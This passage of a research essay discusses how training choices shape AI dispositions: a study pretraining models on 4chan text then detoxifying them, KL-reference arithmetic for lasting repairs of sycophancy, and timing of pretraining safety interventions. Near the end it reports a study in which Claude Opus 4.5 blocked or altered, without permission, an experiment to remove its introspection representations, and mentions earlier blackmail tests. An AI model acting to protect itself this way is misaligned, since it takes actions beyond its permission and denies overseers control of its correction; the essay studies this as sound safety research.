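Some researchers go further and argue that a corpus should contain bad examples. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, up to 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, of replies to prompts about 13 groups of people.

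| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean one, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning.

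Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few examples of toxicity represents it in a way that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it either fails or damages other abilities. More examples let the model represent toxicity separately. In a toy model, rare patterns overlapped less with others as their share of the data grew. After the language models were trained on 4chan, simple classifiers could also identify toxic text more accurately from the models' internal activations.

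The odds formula misses this effect because it treats the reward and the model's ability to respond to it as fixed. A starting model with more of a bad trait can end up with less of it if later training works better. But the effect isn't dependable, because negative documents in *Alignment Pretraining* improved behaviour only when they were included throughout the model's training.

Li and colleagues' experiment was also narrow, using small models and a trait, toxicity, that software can score automatically. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training text and rose at larger shares. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Above all, adding examples of a trait helps only if developers then act to reduce it. If they don't know about the trait, the added examples only make the starting model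 worse.

### Repairs before and after the reference is frozen

A repair can be more likely to last if developers make it before they freeze the reference model. Suppose a model agrees with 5% of falsehoods, and developers use fine-tuning to cut the odds of agreement tenfold, lowering the rate to 0.5%. If they then freeze the repaired model as the reference, later training with a KL penalty and a reward that is neutral about agreement keeps the rate at 0.5%. If raters slightly favour agreement, with a reward gap of 0.1 and a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the rate rises to only 1.4%.

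Now suppose the developers keep using a reference they froze before the repair. The optimum depends on the reference and the reward, not on the weights from which training starts. The penalty therefore pulls the rate back towards 5% if the reward is neutral, and the optimum is 12.5% if the reward has the same slight preference for agreement. To hold the rate at 0.5%, the reward would have to disfavour agreement by 0.23 for as long as training continued. A real run might stop before the penalty had undone the whole repair.

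Developers can avoid this by making the repaired model the new reference, once they have checked what else the repair changed.

Changing the model isn't enough to remove a disposition that the retained human data also shows. If a fifth of each round's data is human text that shows 5% agreement, and nothing selects against agreement, a model repaired to 0.5% returns to 4.5% after ten rounds. This assumes that the human text and the model's replies are the same kind of text. To make the repair last, developers have to change the retained text too, or keep filtering the model's replies and accept the minimum that the human text sets.

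A repair before anchoring can begin partway through pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the data sources the same and varied when they introduced measures such as rephrasing harmful content. Models were often most robust to later harmless fine-tuning when these measures began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining, after an initial phase on safe text only. Introducing the measures from the start made it easier to steer models towards safe answers.

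The experiments on documents are consistent with the advice to repair early, since both Kutasov and colleagues and *Model Spec Midtraining* taught principles before the final stages of training. But neither compared making the same repair before and after freezing a reference, so the claim about the anchor's effect is supported by the mathematics, not by these experiments.

### Dispositions that nobody has found

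Most of these methods require developers to know what they want to remove. A reward has to detect the disposition, a filter needs a description of it, and unlearning needs examples of it. Persona-vector steering and inoculation prompting also require someone to name the trait. To choose a better reference, developers have to compare candidates on prompts that reveal how they differ.

The alternative is a correction broad enough to affect dispositions that nobody has identified. Anthropic's advice dataset and constitution documents are the best evidence that this can work, because they reduced blackmail without containing similar scenarios. In a smaller example, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a model on documents about animals that never mentioned people, and the model also became more compassionate towards humans. This effect remained after some further training.

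A broad correction can still miss many failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers, including Claude models that Anthropic trained with the improved methods. In one invented scenario, an AI company planned to remove a model's internal representations of its own introspection, and the model running the experiment had objected. Claude Opus 4.5 had never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests, but it blocked or altered this experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs. It did tell the team what it had done.

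Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying versions of it on Opus 4.5, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. If developers froze that model as a reference because it had passed the blackmail tests, a KL penalty would help preserve this tendency too.
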